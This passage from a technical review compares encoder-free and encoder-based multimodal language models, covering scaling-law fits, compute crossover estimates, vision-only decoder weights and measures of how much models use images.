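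Loss tends to fall smoothly as developers spend more compute on training. A scaling law is a formula for this fall, fitted to the results of many training runs:

$$L=E+K\,C^{-\gamma}$$

Here $C$ is the training compute in arithmetic operations (FLOPs). $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, since no model can predict exactly how a person will word a caption. $K$ scales the gap between the loss and $E$, and $\gamma$ sets how fast that gap shrinks as compute grows. Ten times the compute halves the gap if $\gamma$ is 0.30 and reduces it to 42% of its size if $\gamma$ is 0.38.

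Training a decoder with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ FLOPs, so the same compute budget can train a large model on few tokens or a small model on many. A common way to compare designs fairly is to train several sizes of each design at every budget, fit a curve to the losses at each budget, and find its lowest point. Researchers then fit each design's scaling law to those lowest points.

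A design that starts with a higher loss can still reach a lower loss than the other design if its $\gamma$ is larger. The fitted law gives an estimate of the scale at which this will happen, even if models of that size are too expensive to train, but the estimate depends on the law continuing to hold.

### Both designs from scratch

In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) trained 457 models with decoders of about 0.3 to 4 billion parameters. They trained every part from random weights, including the image encoder, which was larger in models with larger decoders. The standard training mix was 45% image captions, 45% web documents with images among the text, and 10% plain text. They split each 224-by-224-pixel image into 256 patches.

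Shukor and colleagues averaged the loss over held-out examples of all three kinds of data. It fell in proportion to $C^{-0.0492}$ without an encoder and $C^{-0.0494}$ with one, so doubling the compute lowered the loss by about 3% in either design. The exponents are so small partly because this fit has no floor $E$. The encoder-free models were slightly ahead at small sizes, but their lead shrank as the models grew. They also needed fewer parameters to reach the lowest loss for a given compute budget. The paper concluded that an encoder has no inherent advantage.

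They also tuned two models of about 1.5 billion parameters on LLaVA's instruction data and tested them on questions about images. The encoder-free model averaged 47.6 on five benchmarks, and the encoder-based one averaged 46.8. On TextVQA, which requires reading text in images, the encoder-free model led 28.1 to 25.8.

These results concern encoders trained from scratch, unlike the pretrained CLIP encoder in LLaVA. In a separate experiment, Shukor and colleagues compared a model with a pretrained CLIP encoder to one without an encoder, starting both from a pretrained language model. With longer training, the encoder-free model caught up on plain text and on documents with images, but catching up on captions was harder.

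### A pretrained encoder's head start

*How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) measured that head start across a range of model sizes. The study used 11 mixture-of-experts decoders with 1.1 to 44 billion total parameters, with 71 million to 2.4 billion active for each token. One set of models had a pretrained SigLIP 2 encoder of about 400 million parameters, which continued to train with the decoder. The other set had a light patch projection adapted from Gemma 4 12B. Both sets received the same pixels and used one visual token per 32×32-pixel square.

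For text that accompanies images, they fitted the following laws to six budgets between $10^{20}$ and $10^{21}$ FLOPs:

$$L_{\text{free}}=0.403+K_{\text{free}}\,C^{-0.378},\qquad L_{\text{enc}}=0.403+K_{\text{enc}}\,C^{-0.300}$$

The encoder-free models had the higher loss at every budget, but their loss fell faster. Extended beyond the measured range, the two curves cross at $C^*=6.1\times10^{21}$ FLOPs. Setting the two losses equal gives the compute that an encoder-free model needs, as a multiple of what an encoder-based model needs for the same loss:

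$$\frac{C_{\text{free}}}{C_{\text{enc}}}=\left(\frac{C^*}{C_{\text{free}}}\right)^{0.378/0.300-1}\approx\left(\frac{C^*}{C_{\text{free}}}\right)^{0.26}$$

The multiple falls from about 2.9 at $10^{20}$ FLOPs to 1.6 at $10^{21}$ and 1 at the crossover. Large developers already train far beyond that point. Chen and colleagues estimate that training Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, took about $10^{25}$ FLOPs, more than a thousand times the compute at the crossover.

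To reach the same loss, an encoder-free model also needed a larger decoder, which used about 1.25 times as much compute per token. This is plausible if the decoder also has to do the encoder's work. Developers often train a small model for longer than is optimal so that the final model takes less compute to run, and this practice suits the encoder-free design less well. With five times the optimal number of tokens for each model size, the predicted crossover moves to $1.2\times10^{22}$ FLOPs.

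When encoder-free models catch up depends heavily on the subject. At the largest training budget, they already nearly matched models with encoders on science and mathematics, and the gap on charts was narrowing quickly. According to the fits, they would catch up much later on captions, software screenshots and reading text in images. The science material consists mainly of text, symbols and simple diagrams, so a model that has extracted the symbols can rely on its language ability for the rest, which it can't do when captioning a natural photograph.

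The encoder-free models were also behind on 11 benchmarks that Chen and colleagues ran without instruction tuning, giving each model three solved examples. The table shows some scores for the smallest and largest decoders tested this way, after about 100 billion training tokens.

| Benchmark | 6.1B, encoder | 6.1B, encoder-free | 33B, encoder | 33B, encoder-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned documents (DocVQA) | 39.6 | 15.4 | 68.9 | 57.0 |
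| Charts (ChartQA) | 34.8 | 10.1 | 54.3 | 42.7 |
| School science (ScienceQA) | 50.5 | 47.1 | 66.1 | 62.9 |
| General understanding (MMBench) | 55.6 | 40.1 | 69.1 | 57.6 |
| Object hallucination (POPE) | 66.8 | 60.3 | 71.6 | 61.8 |
| Average of all 11 | 43.5 | 35.5 | 57.7 | 51.2 |

The POPE scores allow a controlled comparison of object hallucination, which isn't possible with released models. The encoder-based model scored higher at all six sizes, by 0.5 to 18 points. But guessing would give 50% accuracy, and several encoder-free models were not far above that. They may have had trouble recognising objects rather than a tendency to invent them.

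This encoder was pretrained, had its own weights and came before the decoder, so the comparison can't show which of these three produced the early advantage.

### Separating pretraining, extra weights and position

Brown and colleagues set out to test these three properties one at a time. Their main comparisons used a language model of either 1.7 or 4 billion parameters and, where there was one, an image encoder of 0.4 billion. They compared models at equal lifetime compute, which adds up every training stage $s$ except the final instruction tuning:

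$$C_{\text{lifetime}}=\sum_s C_s$$

Under this rule, a model with a pretrained encoder has less compute left for training on images and text together. Brown and colleagues then tuned each model on the same instruction data and averaged its scores on 16 benchmarks of questions about images.

To test pretraining, they pretrained encoders in four ways on the same images. MetaCLIP matches images to captions, as CLIP does. WebSSL learns from images alone. Cap learns to write captions, and CapPa adds a harder version in which the model predicts all the words at once.

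| Image encoder | 1.7B language model | 4B language model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch with the language model | 49.0 | 51.2 |
| WebSSL | 49.3 | 48.1 |
| Cap | 48.3 | 46.6 |
| MetaCLIP | 47.5 | 46.5 |
| CapPa | 47.2 | – |
| MetaCLIP, kept frozen | 45.5 | – |

The encoder trained from scratch did about as well as the best pretrained encoder with the smaller language model, and better than all the pretrained encoders with the larger one. The gap was bigger with the larger model partly because pretraining used a larger share of the total compute budget, about 27% for the 4-billion-parameter models compared with 15% for the 1.7-billion-parameter ones. Pretraining took the same amount of compute in both cases, but the 4-billion-parameter models had a smaller total budget.

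The encoder's extra weights mattered much more. At $2.6\times10^{21}$ FLOPs, the 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 44.4 with a from-scratch encoder and 39.0 without one. To test whether the encoder helped only by making the model bigger, Brown and colleagues gave the encoder-free model 0.4 billion extra parameters that all tokens used. Its average didn't improve, whether they made its layers wider (38.6) or added more layers (38.7). The encoder's size mattered less, since one with only 50 million parameters still raised the average to 41.1.

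Adding enough parameters to an encoder-free model can make up for the missing encoder. When all models were trained on the same number of tokens, an encoder-free model with 0.8 billion extra parameters in its feed-forward networks scored 44.4, about the same as the encoder-based model's 44.2. The added parameters were twice as many as the encoder's, and the model needed a third more compute.

### Vision-only weights in the early layers

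The encoder's weights serve only images, and they come before the language model. To separate these two properties, Brown and colleagues moved the same 0.4 billion parameters inside the language model but reserved them for visual tokens. Let $m_i$ be 1 if position $i$ holds a visual token and 0 if it holds text. In each chosen layer, every attention matrix $W_P$ gains a vision-only partner $\Delta W_P$:

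$$P(z_i)=W_P\,z_i+m_i\,\Delta W_P\,z_i,\qquad P\in\{Q,K,V,O\}$$

The letters $Q$, $K$ and $V$ stand for the query, key and value, and $O$ for the matrix that processes the output of attention. The vector $z_i$ is the input to the matrix in question. The feed-forward step gains a partner in the same way:

$$h'_i=h_i+F(N(h_i))+m_i\,\Delta F(N(h_i))$$

Here $h_i$ is the vector at position $i$ after attention, $N$ is a normalization, $F$ is the feed-forward network that all tokens share, and $\Delta F$ is the vision-only one. For text, $m_i$ is zero, so the added terms are zero. The added terms are also zero for images at the start of training, because $\Delta W_P$ and the last matrix in $\Delta F$ start at zero.

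These weights add to the shared ones, whereas CogVLM's visual expert replaces them. A visual token therefore still benefits from what the shared weights have learned, and the developer can choose how many parameters to add. However, the shared weights train on both images and text, so this design lacks CogVLM's guarantee that the base model's text-only answers stay the same.

Brown and colleagues looked for the best place for the new weights using a version with only the feed-forward part, because vision-only attention matrices in every layer would have used up nearly the whole budget. All the models in the next table had a 1.7-billion-parameter language model and used $2.6\times10^{21}$ FLOPs.

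| Where the extra 0.4 billion parameters are | Tokens that use them | Average, 16 benchmarks | Reading and charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | Visual | 44.4 | 38.2 |
| No extra parameters | – | 39.0 | 25.2 |
| First eight layers | Visual | 45.0 | 36.0 |
| First eight layers, as a separate branch | All | 42.3 | 30.8 |
| All 28 layers | Visual | 39.4 | 31.3 |
| Eight layers spread over the model | Visual | 37.6 | 28.1 |
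| Last eight layers | Visual | 35.1 | 23.3 |

The new weights did as well as an encoder when placed in the first eight layers, but in the last eight they left the model worse than one with no extra weights. Brown and colleagues suggest that visual tokens benefit most from their own weights while they still resemble raw pixels. Text-only scores differed little among these models.

The difference between 45.0 and 44.4 is too small to matter. The full version, which divides its parameters between attention and the feed-forward step, scored 42.6 at this budget, but at the largest budget it scored 49.2 to the encoder's 48.9. With the 4-billion-parameter language model, the figures were 54.3 and 54.5. A single run can apparently be off by a point or two. The encoder-free model's lower scores are more reliable evidence because they appeared at every budget and both sizes.

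Brown and colleagues also trained models at five sizes from 0.6 to 6.4 billion parameters, and enlarged the encoder or the vision-only weights in proportion. At 1.7 billion parameters and above, the encoder-free models needed 2.6 to 3.1 times as much compute as the encoder-based models to reach the same average score on questions about images. The models with vision-only weights in their early layers needed about as much compute as those with an encoder.

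Most open-weight developers add vision to a finished language model, so another experiment started from a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained only on text. Here the encoder-free design fell further behind. It scored 39.8, compared with 48.6 for a design with an encoder trained from scratch and 50.1 for one with vision-only weights in the first eight layers. Copying all the language model's layers for visual tokens, similar to CogVLM but without an encoder, gave 43.3. Copying only the first eight layers gave 48.5 and added less than a third as many parameters.

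### Was the encoder undertrained?

Shukor et al. and Brown et al. both trained the two designs from scratch, but only Brown et al. found that the encoder helped. They attribute the disagreement to two choices in Shukor et al.'s earlier study.

The first is the encoder's learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes its weights. Shukor and colleagues tried a tenth, a hundredth and a thousandth of the decoder's rate for their from-scratch encoder, but report no run at the full rate. Brown and colleagues tried reduced rates with a 1-billion-parameter language model:

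| Model | Caption loss, in nats | Average on questions about images |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder at the full learning rate | 1.096 | 36.3 |
| Encoder at a tenth of the rate | 1.211 | 32.8 |
| Encoder at a hundredth of the rate | 1.230 | 31.2 |
| Encoder-free | 1.243 | 31.0 |

At a hundredth of the rate, the encoder's advantage almost disappeared. When the researchers also replaced their machine-written captions with the original web captions, the encoder-free model reached a slightly lower caption loss than the encoder-based one, as in the earlier study.

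An undertrained encoder is therefore a likely explanation, but not a proven one. In Shukor and colleagues' own sweep, accuracy after instruction tuning was higher at a hundredth of the full rate (38.8) than at a tenth (34.8), so raising it to the full rate might have made their encoder worse. The best rate can also depend on other parts of the training procedure, such as the optimizer. Shukor and colleagues used AdamW throughout, while Brown and colleagues used a newer optimizer, Muon, for most of the weights. Only a full-rate run in the original set-up could show whether undertraining was the cause.

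The other possible cause is the choice of measure. Loss averaged over captions, documents and plain text covers a lot of text that a model can predict without the image. In one pair of 1.7-billion-parameter models, Brown and colleagues found the same average loss with and without an encoder, but the model with the encoder scored 4.8 points higher on questions about images. Loss on captions alone closely tracked the question-answering scores.

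In *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, Ge, Li and Qiu (2026) found that even the loss on text about images can be a misleading measure of how much a model uses the image. As one of their encoder-free models trained, its loss on scanned documents fell from 2.35 to 1.52 nats. Replacing the scans with a plain grey image never raised the loss by more than 0.11 nats, so nearly all the improvement came from better prediction of language.

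But the averaged loss can't fully explain the conflict, because Shukor and colleagues also found no advantage for the encoder in question answering. This result suggests that the encoder's training is part of the explanation.

Two of Brown and colleagues' choices may also have favoured the encoder. They selected the mix of text and image data by training encoder-based models, and they chose the encoder's shape from eight candidates at the budget used in several of their main comparisons. Neither choice seems enough to produce a five-point gap, since all eight encoders beat the encoder-free model.

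### Does pretraining help if it is free?

Counting the encoder's pretraining compute makes sense for a company that plans one large project from the beginning, but a university group that downloads SigLIP 2 spends none of its own compute on pretraining it. Training SigLIP 2's image encoder alone would have taken about $2.4\times10^{22}$ FLOPs, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That is roughly four times the budget at which Chen and colleagues expect encoder-free models to catch up. They counted only the decoder's compute. Also counting the encoder's share of the joint training would let encoder-free models catch up at a smaller budget, though they don't say by how much, and counting its pretraining would favour those models far more.

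Brown and colleagues therefore ran a test that didn't count the compute used for pretraining. They gave all models the same joint training and varied only how long the MetaCLIP encoder had trained beforehand. More pretraining raised the encoder's accuracy at classifying photographs from 80.4% to 84.4%, but the finished model's average score on questions about images fell from 43.2 to 41.6. A model whose encoder had no pretraining scored 43.5. When the language model had already trained on text, the model with the pretrained MetaCLIP encoder scored 43.5, compared with 48.6 for one with an encoder trained from scratch.

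The pretrained encoders in these experiments had learned from the same images that the models later used. A downloaded encoder has usually learned from billions of other images, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out a benefit from those extra images. Brown and colleagues' training budgets were also large enough for a new encoder to learn a great deal. Ge and colleagues put an untrained copy of SigLIP 2's architecture in front of a 158-million-parameter decoder and trained on 8 billion tokens, less than a fifth of the smallest budget in Brown and colleagues' main comparisons. This encoder extracted no more from images than a plain patch projection did, while a frozen, pretrained SigLIP 2 helped considerably. Pretraining is therefore most likely to help when a developer has little compute or few images.

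### Will encoder-free models catch up?

Chen and colleagues predict the crossover at six times their largest compute budget. To test their scaling laws, they fitted them to the smaller budgets and predicted the loss at a budget 2.5 times larger, with errors of about 2% or less. They also resampled the errors of the fit, which gave an 80% interval for the crossover of $4.2\times10^{21}$ to $1.0\times10^{22}$ FLOPs.

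That interval is valid only if the formula is right, including its assumption that both designs have the same floor, 0.403 nats. With a shared floor, the curve that falls faster must eventually cross the other, and only the crossing point is uncertain. Chen and colleagues justify the assumption by arguing that the floor depends on the data, which is the same for both designs. They found that encoder-free loss falls faster for every shared floor they tried, but they didn't rely on separate floors because six budgets are too few to estimate them. Brown and colleagues did fit separate floors for caption loss, and got 0.59 nats with an encoder and 0.70 without. If those fits are right, encoder-free models would remain behind even with unlimited parameters and data. However, fits to such a small range can't establish either floor with any confidence.

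Actual results at larger budgets are a better test. Brown and colleagues' largest models, with 6.4 billion parameters and $3.1\times10^{22}$ FLOPs of training, scored 54.6 with an encoder and 49.1 without. This does not necessarily refute Chen and colleagues' prediction, even though the budget is five times their predicted crossover. Their figure covers only training on data with images, which made up 30% of Brown and colleagues' training, or about $9\times10^{21}$ FLOPs. Brown and colleagues also trained their models on 128 tokens per parameter, far more than the 20 or so that developers often treat as optimal for text. For models trained that long, Chen and colleagues put the crossover later, at around $1.2\times10^{22}$ FLOPs.

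The trend is harder to reconcile. Over the range of sizes where Brown and colleagues found a steady compute multiple of about three, Chen and colleagues' scaling laws predict a fall from about 2.6 to 1.3, even after allowing for the long training. The score gap did narrow in some of Brown and colleagues' runs, from 6.8 to 2.8 points with the 4-billion-parameter language model. But scores rise more slowly at large budgets, so a smaller gap in points can still represent a large difference in compute. For example, the encoder-free model needed $2.9\times10^{22}$ FLOPs to reach 51.7, while the encoder-based one reached 51.9 with $1.2\times10^{22}$.

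The encoder's size could have limited Chen and colleagues' largest models, because they kept it at 400 million parameters while the decoder grew. Brown and colleagues tested this with a 6.4-billion-parameter decoder, comparing encoders of 0.4 billion and 1.7 billion parameters. At the largest of three budgets, the smaller encoder scored 53.1 and the larger 52.8, while the encoder-free model scored 47.5. The results at the other two budgets were similar. A small encoder therefore doesn't seem to hold back a decoder of that size.

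The type of decoder may matter more. Brown and colleagues used dense decoders, in which every token passes through the same weights. In Chen and colleagues' decoders, each token passes through only some of 256 groups of weights, called experts, so some experts in a large model can in effect specialize in images. They found signs of this in their encoder-free models, where visual tokens concentrated on fewer experts. If experts can replace vision-only weights, a mixture-of-experts model would need an encoder less as it grows. Nobody has tested this by training both kinds of decoder in one study.

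The training task could also affect whether an encoder helps. Tuna-2 overtook its encoder-based counterpart late in training, but it learned both to describe images and to generate them.

### When the encoder-free model receives larger images

Brown and colleagues found one case in which an encoder-free model caught up with the encoder-based one without vision-only weights in the decoder. They replaced the single patch projection with a hierarchical multilayer perceptron like Inkling's. Their perceptron has 44 million parameters, about a ninth as many as the encoder.

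With 224-pixel images, this module lowered the model's score from 39.0 with a single projection to 35.9. With 640-pixel images cut into 40-pixel patches, it produced the same 256 visual tokens from about eight times as many pixels. At $5.2\times10^{21}$ FLOPs, the model with this module and the larger images averaged 40.2, the same as the encoder-based model, while a single projection of 224-pixel images averaged 36.9. (These scores are lower than earlier ones because the researchers didn't raise the number of visual tokens for the final tuning.) Reading improved most, from 17.5 with the single projection to 26.7, close to the 26.9 with the encoder.

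This comparison shows that a module that needs little computation can make up for a missing encoder by supplying more detail without lengthening the sequence. That helps developers who want to avoid the encoder's computation, and it may explain why Thinking Machines Lab chose such a module for Inkling. The comparison doesn't show that the two designs are equal when both receive large images, because the encoder still received 224-pixel images. An encoder that compressed 640-pixel images into 256 tokens would probably have improved as well.

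### Where the three studies agree

All three groups found that the choice of design has little effect on how well a model handles plain text. Chen and colleagues measured text exponents of 0.0973 without an encoder and 0.0979 with one, and the compute needed for a given text loss differed by about 2%. In Brown and colleagues' fits, the two designs needed the same compute for text. Shukor and colleagues' separate curves for text were also similar. The forgetting seen in EVE therefore comes from adding images to a finished language model without enough text, and a model that trains on both from the beginning can avoid it.

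None of the studies found a size at which encoder-free models stopped improving. Where the encoder had an advantage on the overall measures, encoder-free models needed roughly two to four times the training compute to match it. A large developer could accept that if the simpler design saved money elsewhere. The disadvantage is greater for small developers and for anyone who needs a model to read documents. Chen and colleagues and Brown and colleagues both found that encoder-free models were much worse at reading, though Shukor and colleagues' small TextVQA comparison found the opposite.

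The studies also suggest that images benefit from some weights of their own, wherever in the model those weights are. Shukor and colleagues trained encoder-free mixture-of-experts models in which some experts came to specialise in images or text without being assigned to either, especially in the first and last layers. These models beat dense ones with the same number of active parameters, as well as models in which the researchers had assigned one feed-forward network to images and another to text. The second result does not rule out a benefit from vision-only weights, because the strict division also left visual tokens without access to shared feed-forward weights. Brown and colleagues' more successful design keeps the shared weights and adds vision-only weights only in the layers where images first enter the language model.

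## What does an encoder supply, and what takes its place in a pure decoder?

The controlled comparisons use loss and benchmark scores to measure how much an image encoder helps, but they don't show what it contributes. To find out, Ge and colleagues damaged images in two ways and measured how much worse the model then predicted the accompanying text.

### Visual information gain

Their measure, visual information gain, requires three passes over the same text. In one pass the model receives the real image, and in another a plain grey image of the same size. In the remaining pass it receives the real image cut into squares of 32 by 32 pixels and rearranged at random. The average losses then satisfy

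$$\underbrace{L_{\text{grey}}-L_{\text{real}}}_{\text{total gain}}=\underbrace{L_{\text{grey}}-L_{\text{shuffled}}}_{\text{global information}}+\underbrace{L_{\text{shuffled}}-L_{\text{real}}}_{\text{layout information}}$$

Global information is whatever still helps the model after the squares are shuffled, such as colours, textures and the shapes of single letters. Layout information depends on how the squares fit together. Reading relies mainly on layout information, because scattered letters no longer spell words.

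Ge and colleagues compared two models with the same 323-million-parameter decoder after 40 billion training tokens. One received image patches through a linear projection, and the other had a frozen, pretrained SigLIP 2 encoder. These are their losses, in nats, on text about scanned documents:

| Model | Grey image | Shuffled image | Real image | Global information | Layout information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
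| No encoder | 1.62 | 1.58 | 1.52 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Frozen SigLIP 2 | 1.75 | 1.62 | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.70 |

The document raises the typical probability of the correct token from 20% to 22% without an encoder, and from 17% to 40% with SigLIP 2.

The encoder lowers the loss by 0.60 nats (1.52 − 0.92) on real documents but raises it by 0.04 on shuffled ones, so its whole advantage on documents depends on how the image is arranged.

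The encoder-based model also does worse than the other model on a grey image, probably because it has learned to rely on the picture. This inflates its total gain, so the two models' totals aren't directly comparable. The losses on real and shuffled images don't have this problem.

### What the SigLIP 2 encoder adds

The same pattern holds for nearly all the image types that Ge and colleagues tested.

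| Image type | Shuffled, no encoder | Shuffled, SigLIP 2 | Real, no encoder | Real, SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioned photographs | 2.84 | 2.85 | 2.61 | 2.12 |
| Charts | 1.65 | 1.74 | 1.17 | 0.91 |
| General questions | 1.16 | 1.18 | 1.09 | 1.02 |
| Scanned documents | 1.58 | 1.62 | 1.52 | 0.92 |
| Science and mathematics figures | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Software screenshots | 1.41 | 1.40 | 1.38 | 0.70 |

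With shuffled images, the two models are within 0.04 nats on every image type except charts, where the encoder-based model is 0.09 nats worse. With real images, the encoder-based model is ahead on every type, and its lead is largest on screenshots and documents, which contain the most text. Its lead is smaller on charts and science figures, the two subjects on which Chen and colleagues expect encoder-free models to catch up first.

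A model's loss on documents could fall for reasons other than reading them, so Ge and colleagues also checked the digits in answers about documents. They gave each model the correct text up to each digit and counted how often it ranked the right digit first. The SigLIP 2 model's accuracy rose from 62.4% with a grey image to 89.9% with the real one, while encoder-free models of four sizes gained only 1.7 to 3.4 points. On screenshots, the models had to give the approximate position of a button or other target. The real image added 46.7 points for the encoder-based model and at most 10.8 for the others.

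SigLIP 2 never trained on scrambled pictures, so it may process even the individual squares badly. Ge and colleagues therefore also replaced each document with a different real one, which raised the loss by 0.89 nats for the encoder-based model and 0.09 for the encoder-free model. Shuffling larger squares of 128 pixels, which leave whole words intact more often, raised the loss by 0.42 nats with the encoder and 0.05 without. The encoder-based model clearly gets far more from the particular document it is given, but it is less certain how much of that information is global and how much is layout.

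### What small encoder-free models learn first

The encoder-free models in this study had 158 million to 1.04 billion parameters, and most of what they learned was language. After 40 billion tokens, replacing a grey image with the real one lowered their loss by only 3% on screenshots and 6 to 8% on documents, but by 30 to 46% on charts. With SigLIP 2 as the encoder, the real image lowered the loss by 52% on screenshots and 47% on documents, so these images do contain information that helps predict the text.

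After one billion tokens, global information was already worth 0.30 to 0.50 nats on captions, while layout information was worth at most 0.03. Layout information then grew slowly, and on most image types larger decoders didn't acquire it any faster.

Two runs with nearly the same loss can also use images differently. Ge and colleagues trained the 158-million-parameter model once with batches of 128 sequences and once with batches of 512, and the final losses were 1.432 and 1.433 nats. But the model trained with larger batches had less layout information on every image type. It got 39.5% of the screenshot positions right, compared with 44.6% for the model trained with smaller batches.

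The researchers tried two inexpensive ways to improve reading without an encoder. First, they nearly doubled the share of document text in the training data, mostly by repeating the same documents more often, but layout information on documents stayed at 0.04 nats. When they instead cut the patch size from 32 to 16 pixels, layout information fell to 0.01 nats. The smaller patches produced four times as many visual tokens per image, so the model processed about a third as many images in the same number of training tokens.

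If layout information kept growing at the measured rate, the 323-million-parameter model would need about 130 billion training tokens to match the SigLIP 2 model on charts, and more than 900 billion on documents. Both estimates extrapolate far beyond 40 billion tokens, and they would be too high if the model improved suddenly.

### Larger encoder-free models can read

Ge and colleagues also applied the measure to 19 published checkpoints, using the same documents. Because the models' tokenizers differ, the researchers summed each model's loss over the whole text and divided it by the same token count for every model. The table gives the results for the final, instruction-tuned versions.

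| Model | Image encoder | Visual tokens per document, on average | Layout information, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | No | 259 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 4 12B | No | 1,082 | 0.76 |
| NEO-9B | No | 768 | 0.60 |
| Mono-InternVL-2B | No | 3,288 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | Yes | 259 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Yes | 768 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Yes | 1,018 | 0.68 |
| InternVL3-8B | Yes | 3,288 | 0.68 |
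| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | Yes | 576 | 0.19 |

Gemma 4 12B ranged from 0.53 to 0.76 nats across all versions and settings tested, while recent encoder-based models ranged from 0.65 to 0.82. The uncertainty is about 0.08 nats either way, so most differences between individual models are too small to matter. All of these encoder-free models have roughly ten times as much layout information as the ones Ge and colleagues trained.

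The two Gemma models allow a closer comparison. With about 260 visual tokens each, the encoder-based 26B-A4B clearly leads the 12B, by 0.20 nats. This fits the 12B's poor results on documents at small token budgets. However, the models also differ in size and type, so the encoder may not explain the whole gap.

In earlier checkpoints of the encoder-free models, layout information increased as training progressed. It rose from 0.27 nats after the first stage to 0.72 at the end in Mono-InternVL-2B, and from 0.35 to 0.60 in NEO-9B. The cause is unclear because the developers changed both the data and the set of trainable weights between stages. NEO and Mono-InternVL both started from pretrained language models and trained on several hundred million image-text examples, while Ge and colleagues had 19.8 million. Either difference could matter. Model size probably doesn't, since the 2-billion-parameter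 models do as well as the larger ones.

### What CLIP-style encoders miss

LLaVA-1.5 has an image encoder but gets only 0.19 nats of layout information from documents, partly because small print is unreadable in its 336-pixel images. Its encoder, the original CLIP, also misses some visual features at any resolution.

To find visual differences that CLIP captures poorly, *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) collected pairs of images to which CLIP assigns similar vectors but DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions, assigns different ones. Each pair was then inspected, and a question was written about the visible difference. Vision-language models had to answer the same question about both images. All the models tested on this benchmark, called MMVP, struggled with these simple questions, including GPT-4V.

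*ESC* (2026) describes MMVP as 300 questions in 150 pairs. In one pair, the model has to choose between "open" and "closed", and the right answer differs between the two images. A model scores on a pair only if it answers both questions correctly. Random guessing between two options would score 25%, while a model that always gave both images the same answer because it couldn't tell them apart would score zero. *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (2026) lists the nine kinds of visual pattern the questions cover, including the direction an object faces, its position, its state and the number of objects.

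CLIP's training rarely rewards such details. But CLIP's patch vectors for two images may differ even when its summary vectors are close, so MMVP tests both the encoder and the language model's use of the patch vectors.

Researchers still used MMVP in 2026 to evaluate new vision-language methods, so it apparently isn't solved. Others use a version of it to test CLIP encoders directly. According to *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026), that version has only 15 pairs per pattern, so one pair changes a pattern's score by 6.67 points. The paper also reports that the highest scores for one common CLIP encoder come from methods that retrain it with feedback from a large generative model.

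The findings about CLIP and SigLIP 2 are compatible. Both encoders learn by matching images to captions, but SigLIP 2's training adds losses that involve a decoder. Ge and colleagues' results therefore show what one modern encoder supplies, and an older or more narrowly trained encoder may supply much less. When Brown and colleagues attached encoders to a pretrained language model, their CLIP-style encoder, MetaCLIP, did worse than one trained from scratch, mainly on reading, charts and questions that depend on close visual inspection. They think MetaCLIP's weakness on fine detail may explain the gap.

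### How attention shifts toward the image

During training, the loss on text about images fell smoothly in Chen and colleagues' encoder-based models, but in the encoder-free models it fell slowly at first and then sharply.

To find out what had changed, they compared an 8-billion-parameter encoder-free model before and after the drop. At each layer they measured the share of the attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ that went to visual tokens. At layer 12 this share rose from 0.217 to 0.645, close to the level in the encoder-based model, where it was high both before and after.

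They suggest that the slow phase results from a feedback loop. The training loss covers only text, so visual tokens can improve only through the text tokens that attend to them. At first their vectors are uninformative, so the model gives them little attention, and they improve slowly. Once they become useful, they attract more attention and learn faster. A pretrained encoder avoids the problem because its vectors are useful from the start.

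This explanation is plausible, but the attention measurements show only that the two changes coincided. Ge and colleagues estimated from Chen and colleagues' published curves that the drop came after 28 to 32 billion tokens in models with at least 6 billion total parameters, and later in smaller ones. None of Ge and colleagues' own models had such a drop within 40 billion tokens. One of these had 1.04 billion parameters, about as many as were active in a Chen model whose drop came at 31.5 billion tokens. Chen and colleagues used mixture-of-experts decoders and a different optimizer and dataset, any of which might explain the discrepancy. Measuring layout information just before and after the drop would better test whether the model suddenly learns to use the image.

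The slow phase also affects the prediction that encoder-free models will catch up. When Ge and colleagues counted the encoder-free models' compute only from the drop onward, those models no longer improved faster than the encoder-based ones. Part of their apparent scaling advantage may therefore come from spreading the slow phase's fixed amount of compute over longer training.

### Where the decoder processes images

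Chen and colleagues also used cosine similarity to measure how far each token's vector had moved from its starting point at every layer. The vectors of visual tokens changed much earlier in encoder-free models than in encoder-based ones, while the vectors of text tokens changed in nearly the same way in both. The early layers of an encoder-free model's decoder therefore seem to take over the encoder's work.

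To look for experts that specialise in images, Chen and colleagues measured how unevenly the decoder distributed tokens among its experts:

$$\text{MaxVio}=\frac{\max_e n_e-\bar n}{\bar n}$$

where $n_e$ is the number of tokens sent to expert $e$ and $\bar n$ is the average over all experts. Each token uses 8 of 256 experts, so an even distribution would send each expert one token in 32. A value of 1 means that the busiest expert receives twice that. In the four largest sizes, the encoder-free models had consistently higher values for visual tokens than the encoder-based models, while the values for text were similar. The measure doesn't show what the busiest experts do, however.

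Encoder-free models needed about 1% more compute to reach the same loss on text about images when they used a causal mask on visual tokens instead of bidirectional attention between patches. The difference grew with the compute budget, which suggests that larger models make better use of bidirectional attention.

### Implicit encoders in Gemma 4 12B and Inkling-Small

In an encoder-free model, image and text can interact from the first layer. Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, tested whether this happens in the 48-layer Gemma 4 12B and the 42-layer Inkling-Small, a 276-billion-parameter relative of Inkling.

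They gave Gemma 797 photographs, each preceded by blank text, its own caption or captions of other photographs. If the early layers combined text and image, the vectors of the visual tokens would depend on the caption. The researchers compared them with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which in its linear form is

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert}$$

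The rows of $X$ and $Y$ hold a layer's vectors for the same inputs in two different contexts, with each column's average subtracted. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The result is 1 if the two sets of vectors are the same apart from rotation and scale.

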